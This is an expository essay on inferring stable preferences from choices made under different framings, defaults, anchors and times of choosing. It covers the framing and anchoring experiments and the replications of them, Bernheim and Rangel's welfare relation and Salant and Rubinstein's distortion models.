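# Identifying stable preferences from choices made under different framings and defaults

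## What choices can and cannot say about preferences

Revealed preference, the practice of inferring what people prefer from what they choose, has been the dominant approach to welfare in economics for more than half a century. If a shopper takes pears when apples cost the same and lie beside them, an economist can treat the choice as evidence that the shopper prefers pears, without asking about motives or happiness. The inference is straightforward as long as choices depend only on the options. Often they also depend on the wording of the options, on which option a person gets by doing nothing, or on the chooser's mood. A stable preference is a ranking of the options that stays the same when these features change. Researchers in choice theory and behavioural welfare economics ask whether such choices can still show a stable preference, and what an analyst has to assume to find it.

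### The classical method

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the method in 1938. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, describe his aim as basing consumer theory on purchases instead of utility, which nobody can observe. In Samuelson's terms, a bundle of goods x is revealed preferred to a bundle y if the consumer bought x at prices and an income at which y was also affordable. His weak axiom of revealed preference requires that y is then never revealed preferred to x. A consumer who bought x last week when y was affordable violates the axiom by buying y this week if x is still affordable.

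The weak axiom covers only pairs of bundles. With three or more goods, a consumer can satisfy it and still reveal a preference for x over y, y over z and z over x. In 1950 Houthakker extended the requirement to chains of any length and proved that a consumer who meets it behaves as though maximising an ordinal utility function, which records only the order of the bundles. Samuelson had set out to remove utility, but Houthakker's proof restored it as something derived from choices.

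Kenneth Arrow made the theory much simpler in 1959 by considering choices from every finite set of options, or menu, where Samuelson had considered only shopping budgets. If choices from all finite menus satisfy the weak axiom, a single ranking accounts for all of them. When the person picks exactly one option from each menu, the axiom is equivalent to requiring that whatever they pick from a large menu, they also pick from any smaller menu that still contains it. Rubinstein and Salant (2008) call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*.

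This condition is enough to guarantee a ranking that reproduces every choice. The option the person chooses from the full set ranks first, the one they choose from what remains ranks second, and so on until nothing is left. In any menu, the highest-ranked option is one the person chose from a set containing the whole menu, so by the condition they choose it from the menu too. Someone who picks a from {a, b, c} but b from {a, b} has no such ranking, because a would have to rank both above and below b.

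### The disease problem

All of this assumes that a given menu always leads to the same choice. The best-known evidence against this comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to pick one of two programmes against it. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and a separate group read them described as deaths.

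| Wording | Sure programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose it | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are: 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die: 22% chose it | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do: 78% |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so the two sure programmes are identical, and so are the two risky ones. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. They explained it with prospect theory, their account of decisions under risk, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. A certain gain then looks more attractive than a gamble, while a certain loss looks less attractive than one. This explains why the majority changed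 sides, but it does not settle which of the two majorities chose the programme it preferred.

Each student in this experiment saw only one wording, so the experiment did not record any individual switching. Under one wording, 72 per cent of students chose the sure programme, compared with 22 per cent under the other. If the two groups were alike, and ignoring sampling error, this 50-point difference means that at least half of the students would have chosen differently under the other wording. The figure could be as high as 94 per cent (72 plus 22) if no student would have chosen the sure programme under both wordings.

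Imaginary stakes may not explain the result, because a similar effect appeared in a set of problems where one participant in ten played for real money. One group chose between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $45, and 42 per cent chose the $30 option. Another group faced a two-stage game with a 75 per cent chance of ending at once with nothing. Before the game began, they had to choose whether they would receive a sure $30 or an 80 per cent chance of $45 if they reached the second stage. The overall chances were the same as in the simple version (0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20), yet 74 per cent chose the $30. A 1998 meta-analysis by Kühberger of 136 research reports, cited in Grüne-Yanoff's *Framing* (2016), confirmed the effect overall. Its size varied considerably with the design of the experiment, and some of the experiments had little in common with the disease problem beyond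 the label "framing".

This is a direct problem for revealed preference, because most people appear to prefer the sure programme under the first wording and the risky one under the second, even though the options are the same. An economist could restore consistency by treating "200 saved" and "400 die" as different options. But Bernheim and Rangel (2008) point out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that if every feature of a decision problem counts as part of the options, each option appears in only one problem, and a choice made in one setting is no guide to choices in any other.

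### Menus, frames and defaults

The alternative is to leave the options as they are and record the setting separately. Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" for the chooser's own conception of the acts and outcomes. Economists have since used "frame" for a feature of the setting. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, define it as observable information that affects the choice although it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Examples are the order of candidates on a ballot and the default, which is the option a person gets by doing nothing. Bernheim and Rangel use "ancillary condition" for much the same thing, and their examples include the moment of choice and exposure to an arbitrary number. A menu paired with a frame is a generalized choice situation, which Bernheim and Rangel write as (X, d) and Salant and Rubinstein as (A, f). When the same menu leads to different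 choices under two frames, Bernheim and Rangel call this a choice reversal. They avoid the more common "preference reversal", which implies that the preference itself has changed.

An analyst who doesn't record the frame may learn nothing about preferences from choices. Salant and Rubinstein imagine a consumer who attaches a fixed weight to each product, multiplies it by the number of advertisements for that product, and buys the one with the highest result. Enough advertising can make any product the one bought, so an observer who records only menus and purchases will eventually see every product bought from every menu that offers it, which reveals nothing about the weights. An observer who also recorded the number of advertisements could start to work them out.

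In another example, a person goes down a list and takes the first option that is good enough. An observer who ignores the order of the list would see this person as indifferent among all the satisfactory options. But the person may value some of them far more than others, and would then do better if those were listed first.

Whether a feature of a decision belongs to the frame or to the option is a matter of judgement. Bernheim and Rangel suggest testing this by imagining that a planner takes over the decision. A car's colour is the same whoever picks the car, so it belongs to the option, and the planner can sensibly ask which colour the person would have picked. The time at which a person makes up their own mind belongs to the frame, because it refers to that person's act of choosing, which disappears when the planner decides. Bernheim and Rangel concede that other analysts may draw the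 line elsewhere. Reclassifying a feature can make choices that looked inconsistent count as consistent.

### Tea, coffee and identification

Suppose a café brings its customers tea on some mornings and coffee on others, and will change the drink for anyone who asks. One customer drinks tea when tea is the default and coffee when coffee is the default. At least four explanations fit:

- The customer is indifferent between the two drinks.
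- The customer prefers one of them, but not by enough to be worth the trouble of asking.
- The customer is reading the newspaper and never considers the alternative.
- The customer assumes that the café serves whichever drink is better that day, and treats the default as advice.

Experimenters also have difficulty identifying why a default affects choices. Dhingra, Gorn and colleagues (2012) note in *The default pull* that inattention, switching costs, information conveyed by the default and loss aversion (a stronger response to losses than to gains) often produce default effects that nobody can tell apart. Bernheim and Rangel count what a person knows about the options as part of the menu, so if the default conveys real information about quality, changing it also changes the menu, and the default is more than a frame.

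Econometricians call these identification problems. Lewbel (2018) explains in *The Identification Zoo* that identification concerns what one could learn from unlimited data of a given kind, combined with a model's assumptions. Explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict the same observable choices. An unknown quantity is point identified if the data and assumptions leave one possible value, and partially identified (Lewbel's main term is "set identified") if they rule out some values but leave a range.

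The second explanation shows how assumptions do this work. Write u(tea) and u(coffee) for what each drink is worth to the customer in cents, and β for the cost of asking for a change. In a model of defaults that Salant and Rubinstein describe, a person keeps the default if its value plus β is at least the value of the best alternative. Keeping the tea means that u(tea) + β ≥ u(coffee), and keeping the coffee means that u(coffee) + β ≥ u(tea). Together these give

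−β ≤ u(tea) − u(coffee) ≤ β.

If the analyst knows that asking for the other drink costs the customer 20 cents, the values of the two drinks can differ by at most 20 cents, which is partial identification. If asking costs nothing, the customer must value them equally, which is point identification. If the cost of asking, β, could be anything, so could the difference in value, and the choices carry no information about which drink the customer prefers. The choices are also uninformative if the customer is inattentive, because a devoted coffee drinker and a devoted tea drinker who both ignore the alternative to the default make identical choices. Observing more choices under the same two defaults would not help.

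Data other than the choices themselves may help show why people accept a default. Caplin and Martin (2012), in *Defaults and Attention*, used decision time as a proxy for attention and confirmed that some people accept a good default without looking at the options. Experimenters can also design studies to rule out rival explanations. Dhingra and colleagues found a default effect in an experiment that let them exclude all four of the causes they had listed. Three experiments in *Partitioning default effects* (2011) provide evidence that the default can act as a reference point and so change the preference that people construct while deciding. If this is common, there may be no stable preference to identify.

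One response is to infer less from choices. Bernheim and Rangel rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any frame that counts as evidence of preference. This rule leaves the café customer's two drinks unranked.

### Prediction, preference and well-being

An observer might want to know what this customer will drink tomorrow, which drink they prefer, or which drink is good for them. With the rule "takes the default", the observer can predict tomorrow's drink perfectly but can't determine which drink the customer prefers or which is good for them.

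Rubinstein and Salant distinguish behavioural preferences, the ranking that reproduces a person's choices, from mental preferences, the person's actual attitude to the options. They describe someone who receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order and picks A. An observer concludes that this person thinks A is the better candidate, but the person never opened the files and likes whichever is on top. Changing the frame by putting B on top would expose the error, because the person would then pick B. In their more troubling example, a person has clear desires but, through some fault or a bad rule of thumb, always picks the option that satisfies those desires least. The choices are consistent and pass every test that Samuelson or Arrow devised, but they reveal the reverse of the person's true ranking. Varying the menus or frames may not expose the fault. To infer preferences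 from choices, an analyst has to assume that people at least sometimes choose what they prefer, and consistency cannot prove that assumption.

Inferring well-being from preferences requires a separate assumption. A customer may prefer coffee, know exactly how it affects their sleep, and still be worse off for drinking it by a doctor's standard. Salant and Rubinstein consider it a strong assumption to equate choice with well-being, and hold that the two are independent in principle. Bernheim and Rangel instead define welfare in terms of choice. They treat preferences as a convenient tool for summarising and predicting behaviour, so they need no theory of what the chooser really wants. Their approach avoids unverifiable claims about the mind, but it often cannot determine which option is better when choices conflict. To say more about the café customer, one must commit to an explanation of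 why they keep the default.

How much an analyst has to assume depends on the data. Some researchers observe the same chooser under many frames, so they can look for options it never picks or for a pattern in its reversals. If the chooser is a language model, they can test it with as many defaults and wordings as they like. Pension plan records usually show each worker under a single default, so the analyst sees only how the share choosing each option differs between groups, as in the disease problem, and has to infer who would have switched. In work on sales taxes and light bulbs, researchers trust one frame above the rest, such as a price tag that already includes the tax, and use choices made under it to correct those made under other frames. Hunger, anger and fear are harder to treat as frames, because they may change how good an option is for a person as well as which option the person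 picks.

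## Valuations moved by an arbitrary number

An anchor is a number that people consider just before making a judgement. Unlike a default, which is one of the options on offer, an anchor may have nothing to do with the options. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested whether such a number changes what people will pay for ordinary goods. They showed 55 business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) six products with an average retail price of about $70, without mentioning the prices. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay for it.

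These answers could lead to real purchases. A random device determined whether a student's first or second answer counted. If the second counted, a random draw set the price, and the student bought the product if this price was below the maximum they had stated. The stated maximum affected whether the student bought the product but not what they paid, so they had no reason to overstate or understate it.

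| Product | Average maximum, lowest fifth of numbers | Average maximum, highest fifth of numbers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 3.0 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 3.5 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 3.2 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 3.2 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 2.3 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 2.2 |

The order of the valuations hardly changed, even though the amounts varied this much. More than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one.

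The students may have been unsure what these products were like or what they cost in shops. Ariely and colleagues therefore used an unpleasant, high-pitched sound, which had no market price and which people could sample first. The 132 participants, most of them MIT students, listened to it for 30 seconds. One group then said whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, another said whether they would for 50 cents, and a third answered no such question. Over nine rounds, all of them then stated the smallest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average, the 10-cent group for 40 and the third group for 44. Every group wanted more for longer sounds, in similar proportions, and the gap between the groups did not close over the nine rounds.

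Ariely and colleagues suppose that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. The anchor affects where in the range their first answer falls, and they keep later answers consistent with it. Someone who has agreed to pay $25 for the average wine will pay at least that for the rare one. To test this, the researchers gave 44 people three anchors in a row, each with a different sound. One group considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other considered the same amounts in reverse. If the most recent anchor had the stronger effect, the first group would have asked for more than the second for the third sound. The first group asked for 45 cents and the second for 63, so the first anchor had the stronger effect. This makes it difficult to observe one person under two anchors, because the first may influence the answers given after the second.

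They call this combination "coherent arbitrariness." For any one anchor, choices are orderly enough to estimate a demand curve, but another anchor would have produced a different curve. In a version with longer sounds and social security numbers as anchors, people with higher numbers demanded more money, but they did not rank the sound any higher in a list of annoyances that included missing a bus and buying spoiled milk. Another experiment, however, did find anchoring without cash prices.

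### Weaker effects in later experiments

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the procedure for consumer goods in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, using anchors from a spreadsheet's random number generator. Among 79 students who stated selling prices for six goods, the correlation between anchor and price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original. Among another 78 students, who stated buying prices, the correlations were all close to zero. The researchers also found no anchoring when they tested lotteries.

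Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, stayed closer to the original by playing the same sound to 116 students in Bologna. Participants who had considered 50 cents asked for 29 per cent more than those who had considered 10 cents, a difference that was not statistically significant. The original difference was 50 per cent. Like the original team, they counted every answer above 100 cents as 101. Without that adjustment, the two groups' averages were almost identical.

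Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) objected in the Data Colada blog post *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that these results were consistent with the original and had been misdiagnosed as a failure to replicate. Maniadis and colleagues themselves urge caution. Their data are compatible with any difference from 4 cents in the wrong direction to 15 cents in the expected one, so an experiment of this size could not distinguish a moderate effect from none. This range probably overlaps with the original's.

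A larger experiment found no clear effect from anchors that participants could see were random. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) had 316 participants in Amsterdam roll a ten-sided die twice to produce an anchor price between €0 and €9.90, then asked for the lowest price at which each would sell a bottle of wine. The half with higher anchors asked for €6.07 on average and the half with lower anchors for €5.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

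Ioannidis and colleagues also compared 19 studies that used real payments. They found clear effects where the anchor was informative or might have seemed so, and practically none where participants could tell that it was random. Only two studies were of the second kind, their own and the one by Fudenberg and colleagues. Ioannidis and colleagues counted social security numbers as anchors that might have seemed informative, because about a third of the participants in an earlier experiment had thought such a number informative.

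Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found an average correlation of 0.27 between anchor and price, with smaller effects in later studies. For explicitly random anchors the correlation was 0.21, which seems to contradict the Amsterdam result. But Li and colleagues classed social security numbers as random, which may explain part of the disagreement.

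Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, pooled earlier data and ran new replications. Ioannidis and colleagues calculate that high anchors raised valuations in these replications by about 30 per cent. However, the instructions did not rule out a link between the random number and the true price. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis covering numerical judgements of every kind, reports a large effect overall, but a smaller effect or none when the anchors were random numbers or when there were incentives.

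Anchors seem to change what people say they will pay, but threefold differences are unusual, and a number that people know to be random may have little or no effect. If participants take the number as a hint about what a product is worth, they resemble the café customer who treats the default as advice. They may have stable preferences but a false belief about the product.

### From conflicting choices to a ranking

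Bernheim and Rangel's ranking rule works whether such effects are large or small. It starts from a *choice correspondence*, C, which gives the option or options a person is willing to choose from every menu X under every frame d. Nobody can observe a person in every situation, so part of C usually has to come from a model of behaviour. Bernheim and Rangel leave open how the analyst obtains C.

The analyst then decides which situations to accept as evidence of what is better for the person. Bernheim and Rangel call the set of accepted situations the *welfare-relevant domain*, G. It can contain every situation that the model covers or only some of them. They assume that every finite menu appears in G under at least one frame and that the person always chooses something.

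With these two ingredients, the rule that left the café customer's drinks unranked has an exact form, the unambiguous choice relation P\*:

x P\* y if, for every (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y, y is not in C(X, d).

Suppose the most a student would pay for the keyboard ranges from $16 to $56, depending on the anchor. The student would buy it for $10 under every anchor, so having the keyboard for $10 ranks above going without. They would never pay $60, so going without ranks above having it for $60. At $30 the decision depends on the anchor, so P\* leaves the two options unranked.

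The relation cannot contain a cycle. Suppose a ranks above b, b above c and c above a, and a person chooses from a menu of all three. They cannot choose b because a is available, they cannot choose c because b is, and they cannot choose a because c is. This contradicts the assumption that people always choose something. The same argument rules out longer cycles. Every finite menu therefore contains at least one option that no other option in the menu beats, and a series of improvements cannot lead back to where it began.

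But P\* may be intransitive: a can rank above b, and b above c, while a and c remain unranked. Bernheim and Rangel give an example with no frames at all:

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| {a, b} | a |
| {b, c} | b |
| {a, c} | c |
| {a, b, c} | a |

This person never chooses b when a is available, and never chooses c when b is available. Their choice between a and c depends on whether b is also on the menu. If the analyst knew only the choices from the three pairs, P\* would be cyclic, which is why the first assumption also requires the larger menu.

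Bernheim and Rangel also require that if the person chooses an option from a menu in any situation in G, no other option on that menu may rank above it. P\* meets this requirement by construction, since y cannot rank above x if the person has ever chosen x with y available.

Many other relations also never overrule a choice, including one that ranks nothing. Bernheim and Rangel's Theorem 2 establishes that P\* is the most discerning of them. To prove it, suppose another relation ranks x above y where P\* does not. Then in some situation in G the person chose y although x was available, so the other relation overrules that choice. A relation that never overrules a choice can therefore rank only pairs that P\* also ranks, in the same order.

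The theorem does not guarantee that P\* picks out a single best option, or that the person chooses every option it leaves unbeaten. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever it is the only flavour or one of two on offer, but buys nothing when there are thirty. Buying nothing is unbeaten on the long menu because the shopper chose it. Strawberry jam is also unbeaten there, because on the short menus the shopper chooses it over nothing and over each other flavour. The choices do not show which of the two is the better outcome.

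### Why an anchor counts as a frame

Bernheim and Rangel's delegation test, in which someone else makes the decision, also applies to anchors. If a friend buys the keyboard for the student, the keyboard is the same, but the number the student considered beforehand no longer matters. The anchor is therefore a frame, because it is part of the act of choosing. A hungry person remains hungry whoever picks the meal, so hunger is not a frame, and Bernheim and Rangel would describe each option by what the person eats in each state of hunger.

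The delegation test can give a planner the wrong ranking when people care about their own part in a decision. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim 2008) describes someone who can split a sum of money equally with a partner or keep all of it. This person always splits it to avoid feeling guilty, but would be happiest if somebody else imposed the unequal division. Responsibility for the outcome disappears when a planner takes over, so the test treats it as part of the frame. Yet the person may choose the equal split whenever both divisions are available, in which case P\* ranks it above the unequal one. That ranking is wrong if the planner's aim is to make this person feel as good as possible.

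Bernheim gives three possible reasons to respect choices anyway. Choices may be a good stand-in for well-being, a general policy of deferring to them may lead to better government, or they may deserve respect in themselves. An analyst who accepts only the first reason has grounds to distrust P\* whenever guilt, regret or temptation affects a decision.

### Dividing a budget under different anchors

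For an example with numbers, take a person with $12 to divide between two goods that each cost $1 a unit. They buy y units of one and z of the other, so y + z = 12. Their choices maximise

ln y + d ln z,

where the anchor d can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1. A higher anchor makes them want more of the second good. This is a version of Bernheim and Rangel's own model of coherent arbitrariness, in which choices are consistent for any given anchor.

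At the best division, the last dollar spent on each good adds the same amount, so 1/y = d/z, which gives z = dy. Combined with the budget, this means that

z = 12d/(1 + d).

The person buys 4 units of the second good under the lowest anchor and 6 under the highest. Anchors in between produce every amount from 4 to 6. Each of these divisions is the only one the person chooses from the full budget under some anchor, so none of the others can rank above it.

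Any division outside the range can be improved. To check this, an analyst need only compare two bundles at the lowest and highest anchors. The difference in utility between the bundles is linear in d, so if one bundle is better at both of these anchors, it is better at every anchor in between.

| Units of y and z | Utility when d = 0.5 | Utility when d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 3 | 2.75 | 3.30 |
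| 8 and 4 | 2.77 | 3.47 |
| 6 and 6 | 2.69 | 3.58 |
| 4 and 8 | 2.43 | 3.47 |

Under every anchor, buying 8 units of the first good and 4 of the second is better than buying 9 and 3, and buying 6 of each is better than buying 4 and 8. The ranking of 8 and 4 against 6 of each changes with the anchor, so they stay unranked. Under P\*, a planner should avoid buying fewer than 4 or more than 6 units of the second good, but has no reason to prefer one amount within that range to another.

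The ranking can also be interpreted as agreement among several "selves", one for each anchor, each with its own preferences. A change is an improvement if every self prefers it. This is the *multi-self Pareto criterion*, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that it coincides with P\* when every menu can occur with every anchor and choices under each anchor maximise a utility function. Using P\* does not require believing that a person really contains several selves.

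The method can also put bounds on a loss measured in money. Suppose that another person's choices maximise y + 12d ln z, where y is money left for other things and the anchor d again lies between 0.5 and 1. When d is 1, this person buys 12 units of z at $1 each, or 6 units if the price rises to $2. They spend $12 either way, so their only loss from the price rise is 6 units of z, which lowers utility by 12d ln 2, or about $8.32 times d.

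Compensation above $8.32 therefore makes the person better off under every anchor, and compensation below $4.16 leaves them worse off under every anchor. Between those amounts, whether they are better off depends on the anchor. Bernheim and Rangel define two versions of compensating variation, the standard measure of the payment that makes up for a change, one for each bound.

Smaller framing effects would narrow the bounds. If the anchors in the budget example ranged only from 0.70 to 0.75, the unbeaten divisions would contain between 4.94 and 5.14 units of z. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that their welfare measures approach the standard ones as choices approach those of a person who maximises a single utility function. So if random anchors have little effect, as the later experiments suggest, ignoring them would do little harm.

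### A reversal over time

People also reverse choices when only the time of choosing changes. *Present bias* is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. In the usual model, which Bernheim and Rangel trace to work by Laibson and by O'Donoghue and Rabin in the 1990s, a person choosing in period t maximises

u(c<sub>t</sub>) + β[δu(c<sub>t+1</sub>) + δ²u(c<sub>t+2</sub>) + …],

where c is consumption and u its value at the time. The factor δ discounts each further period of delay by the same proportion. The factor β, which lies below 1, reduces the weight of everything that is not immediate.

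A person with β = 0.7 and δ = 1, whose utility u equals the amount of money received, can have 100 on one date or 120 a period later.

| Time of choice | Value of the 100 | Value of the 120 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the 100 is due | 100 | 0.7 × 120 = 84 | 100 |
| One period earlier | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 0.7 × 120 = 84 | 120 |

The payments and their dates are the same in both rows. When both payments are in the future, β reduces them by the same factor and the larger one looks better. Once the 100 is available immediately, β reduces only the 120.

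The time of choosing is part of the frame, so the person chooses the 100 in one frame and the 120 in the other, and P\* ranks neither above the other.

Some think the earlier choice is the better guide because temptation has not yet affected it, while others favour the later choice because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is close. Bernheim and Rangel point out that this dispute cannot be settled from the pattern of choices alone.

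P\* still ranks payments that differ enough. If the later payment were 150, it would be worth 105, which is more than the 100 is worth at either time of choosing, so waiting would rank higher. If it were 90, the person would take the 100 both times. The two options are unranked only when the later payment is between 100 and about 143.

Over longer periods the unranked range can become very wide, because people may decide in many steps. Suppose each period is a day, β is 0.95 and δ is still 1. Someone who makes a single, binding choice between 100 today and a payment in 30 days will wait for anything above about 105. But if they have to decide again every day, they may face smaller payments along the way, each just tempting enough to take. A person who foresees giving in may take the 100 today.

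Bernheim and Rangel prove that if the domain includes every such sequence of decisions, waiting ranks above taking the 100 only if it would still be worthwhile with β applied once for each day of delay. Since 0.95 to the power of 30 is about 0.215, the later payment would have to exceed 466. They conclude that, when periods are short, the full domain may be useful for evaluating brief procrastination but not saving for retirement.

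### Adding and dropping choices

Adding frames to the domain can make P\* rank fewer pairs, but never more. In the budget example, an additional anchor of 2 would lead the person to buy 8 units of z, widening the unbeaten range from 4–6 to 4–8. Even if a student chooses the keyboard over the trackball in a thousand frames, choosing the trackball in just one more leaves the two unranked. Bernheim and Rangel accept that if an analyst included every conceivable situation, choices might conflict so often that they offered almost no guidance.

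Asking the person which of their choices to respect does not help either. Their answer is another choice made in another situation, so adding it to the domain cannot resolve an existing conflict. To make the answer decisive, the analyst would have to drop the choice it contradicts, and would need a reason to trust the answer more. With present bias, the person would have to answer before the 100 was due. They would then be answering from the same distant point of view as in their earlier choice, so their answer could not settle whether that point of view is the right one.

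Bernheim and Rangel propose using other evidence to decide which choices to drop. They would exclude a choice if the person misunderstood which options were available or what their consequences would be. Suppose someone chooses x after hearing both options described aloud, but chooses y when part of the description is in writing. If the written part was handed over in a dark room, it makes sense to trust the choice of x. A brain scan showing damage to the person's visual processing would support the same conclusion.

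Bernheim and Rangel also mention American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. Stepping in front of a car does not show that these visitors want to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation that contradicts the person's choices in situations that are not suspect. Other evidence can thus determine which choices count, but the remaining choices still determine how the options are ranked. The later section on sales taxes and light bulbs describes how economists have done this with real purchases.

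The proposal can correct a mistake only if the person chooses differently in another situation. If someone misjudges an option in every frame and the analyst drops all these choices, the analyst has none left with which to rank the options. For people with severe dementia, whose choices may nearly all be suspect, Bernheim and Rangel suggest substituting the choices of similar people whose decision-making is sound.

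Whether an analyst could drop the choices made after an anchor depends on why the anchor worked. Participants in the sound experiments had just heard what they were pricing, so they were less likely to misunderstand it. But if they took the number as a hint about what listening was worth, as the comparison by Ioannidis and colleagues suggests people often do, they were choosing on false information. An analyst could then keep only the prices from the group without an anchor. Even those prices might be partly arbitrary, since Ariely and colleagues argue that a first valuation is sensitive to all kinds of irrelevant influences, of which the experimenter's number is only one.

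The person knows both amounts and both dates, so misunderstanding does not explain the reversal between 100 and 120. For cases like this, Bernheim and Rangel consider a different rule, keeping only choices that settle a whole plan at once. The argument for it is that such a choice reflects a single point of view, while a decision made in stages mixes several. The rule does not resolve the example, because the person can make a binding choice at either date and the two choices still conflict.

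It does rank plans that differ in the first period, so moving a single unit of money into that period can make two plans comparable. Suppose that, one period before the 100 is due, the alternative is a plan that pays 1 immediately and 119 two periods later. After the first period, the person has either received the 1 or missed it, so they can no longer choose between the two complete plans. Only the early choice counts, and it favours the new plan, which is worth 1 + 0.7 × 119 = 84.3, compared with 70 for the 100.

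Bernheim and Rangel prove that in ordinary saving problems, where a person can shift small amounts between any two periods, the unbeaten plans under this rule are exactly those the person likes best at the start. The first period is special because later choices cannot change earlier consumption, so the result is not evidence that people judge better from a distance. An analyst who has no grounds for dropping either choice must either leave the 100 and the 120 unranked or assume a model of how people come to choose something other than what they prefer.

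## One person with two rankings

A person can have a complete, stable ranking even though an analyst who uses P\* can learn very little about it. In an example from Salant and Rubinstein, three options x, y and z are worth 1, 2 and 3 to someone, and whichever is the default gains a bonus of 1.5. As in the model of the café customer, the person gives up the default only if another option is worth more than the default plus its bonus. In the table, the first number in each bracket is the default's value with its bonus, and the second is the best alternative's value.

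| Menu | x is the default | y is the default | z is the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | x (2.5 against 2) | y (3.5 against 1) | – |
| {y, z} | – | y (3.5 against 3) | z (4.5 against 2) |
| {x, z} | z (2.5 against 3) | – | z (4.5 against 1) |
| {x, y, z} | z (2.5 against 3) | y (3.5 against 3) | z (4.5 against 2) |

The person never takes x when z is available, so P\* ranks z above x. The choice between x and y depends on the default, as does the choice between y and z, so P\* leaves both pairs unranked. The true ranking is z, y, x, and P\* includes only one of the three comparisons in that ranking.

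Treating the unranked pairs as ties would be a mistake. If x were as good as y, and y as good as z, then x would be as good as z, and the person would keep x when it was the default and z was the alternative. But the person never keeps x in that case.

### What a record of the defaults adds

P\* depends only on which options the person ever chooses from each menu. An analyst can therefore calculate it without knowing what the default was on any occasion, as long as every default came up. But without knowing the defaults, the analyst can't tell a person with a complete ranking and a bias from a person with an incomplete ranking and no bias. A second person might prefer z to x, have no view about y, and pick at random among the options that nothing else on the menu beats. This person would also take x or y from the first menu, y or z from the second, z from the third, and y or z from the fourth.

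Salant and Rubinstein prove that this confusion arises whenever two conditions hold. The first is that each frame leads the person to maximise some ranking. The second is that if the person sometimes chooses an option from each of two menus, they also sometimes choose it from the two menus combined.

An analyst who has recorded the defaults and assumes that every option gets the same bonus, β, can work out the whole ranking from the nine choices in the table without knowing the size of β. The person gives up x for z, so u(z) − u(x) > β. They keep y when z is the alternative, so u(z) − u(y) ≤ β. Since z beats x by more than it beats y, y must be worth more than x. They also keep x when y is the alternative, so u(y) − u(x) ≤ β, and by the same reasoning z must be worth more than y.

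The assumption of an equal bonus is essential. If x were worth 2 and y only 1, with a bonus of 0.5 for x and 2.5 for y, all nine choices would be the same, but the person would prefer x to y. The analyst could distinguish the two cases by offering x and y with no default, if such a choice is possible and the person then takes the better option.

In another of Salant and Rubinstein's models, a person considers options in a fixed order of prominence, has time for only the first n, and picks the best of those. Across all values of n, the person always chooses a over b only if a is both more prominent and better. If n isn't recorded, swapping the order of prominence with the order of preference would therefore leave the record of choices unchanged. Recording n makes the two orders easy to separate, because a choice from a pair shows which option is more prominent when the person has time for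 only one, and which they prefer when they have time for both.

Even a full record of someone's choices may not be enough to identify their preferences. Someone who picks the best option in a good mood and the worst in a bad mood displays two rankings, each the reverse of the other. An analyst who knew the person's mood at every choice would still have to decide which ranking to treat as their preference.

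### Mondays and Fridays

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, propose a general method for such cases. Their first example is a person who often chooses from whichever of the options a, b and c are available. The person's choices follow the ranking c, a, b, from best to worst, on Mondays and a, c, b on Fridays. P\* places both a and c above b but doesn't rank them against each other.

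Rubinstein and Salant assume that the person has one true ranking and that some mental process distorts it. They describe the process with a *distortion function*, which lists the rankings that a person with a given true ranking might display. A candidate for the true ranking fits the data if its list contains every ranking the person has displayed. In the classical theory, each list contains only the true ranking, so the person's different rankings on Monday and Friday are enough to refute the theory.

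One possible process is *satisficing*, which Herbert Simon described in 1955. The person takes the first option on a list that is good enough. If none is, they go back and take the best one. The standard for good enough can change from day to day. A satisficer's choices follow a ranking with the satisfactory options at the top, in the order the person examines them, and the others below in their true order.

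If the person examines the options alphabetically, we can work out their true ranking from Monday's. They looked at a before c but took c, so a was not good enough. b ranked below a, so it was not good enough either. Options that are not good enough appear in their true order, so a is better than b. And c is better than a, whether c was good enough or only the best of a poor set. The true ranking must be c, a, b. This also explains Friday's ranking, when the person lowered their standard so that both a and c were good enough, and a came first because they examined it first.

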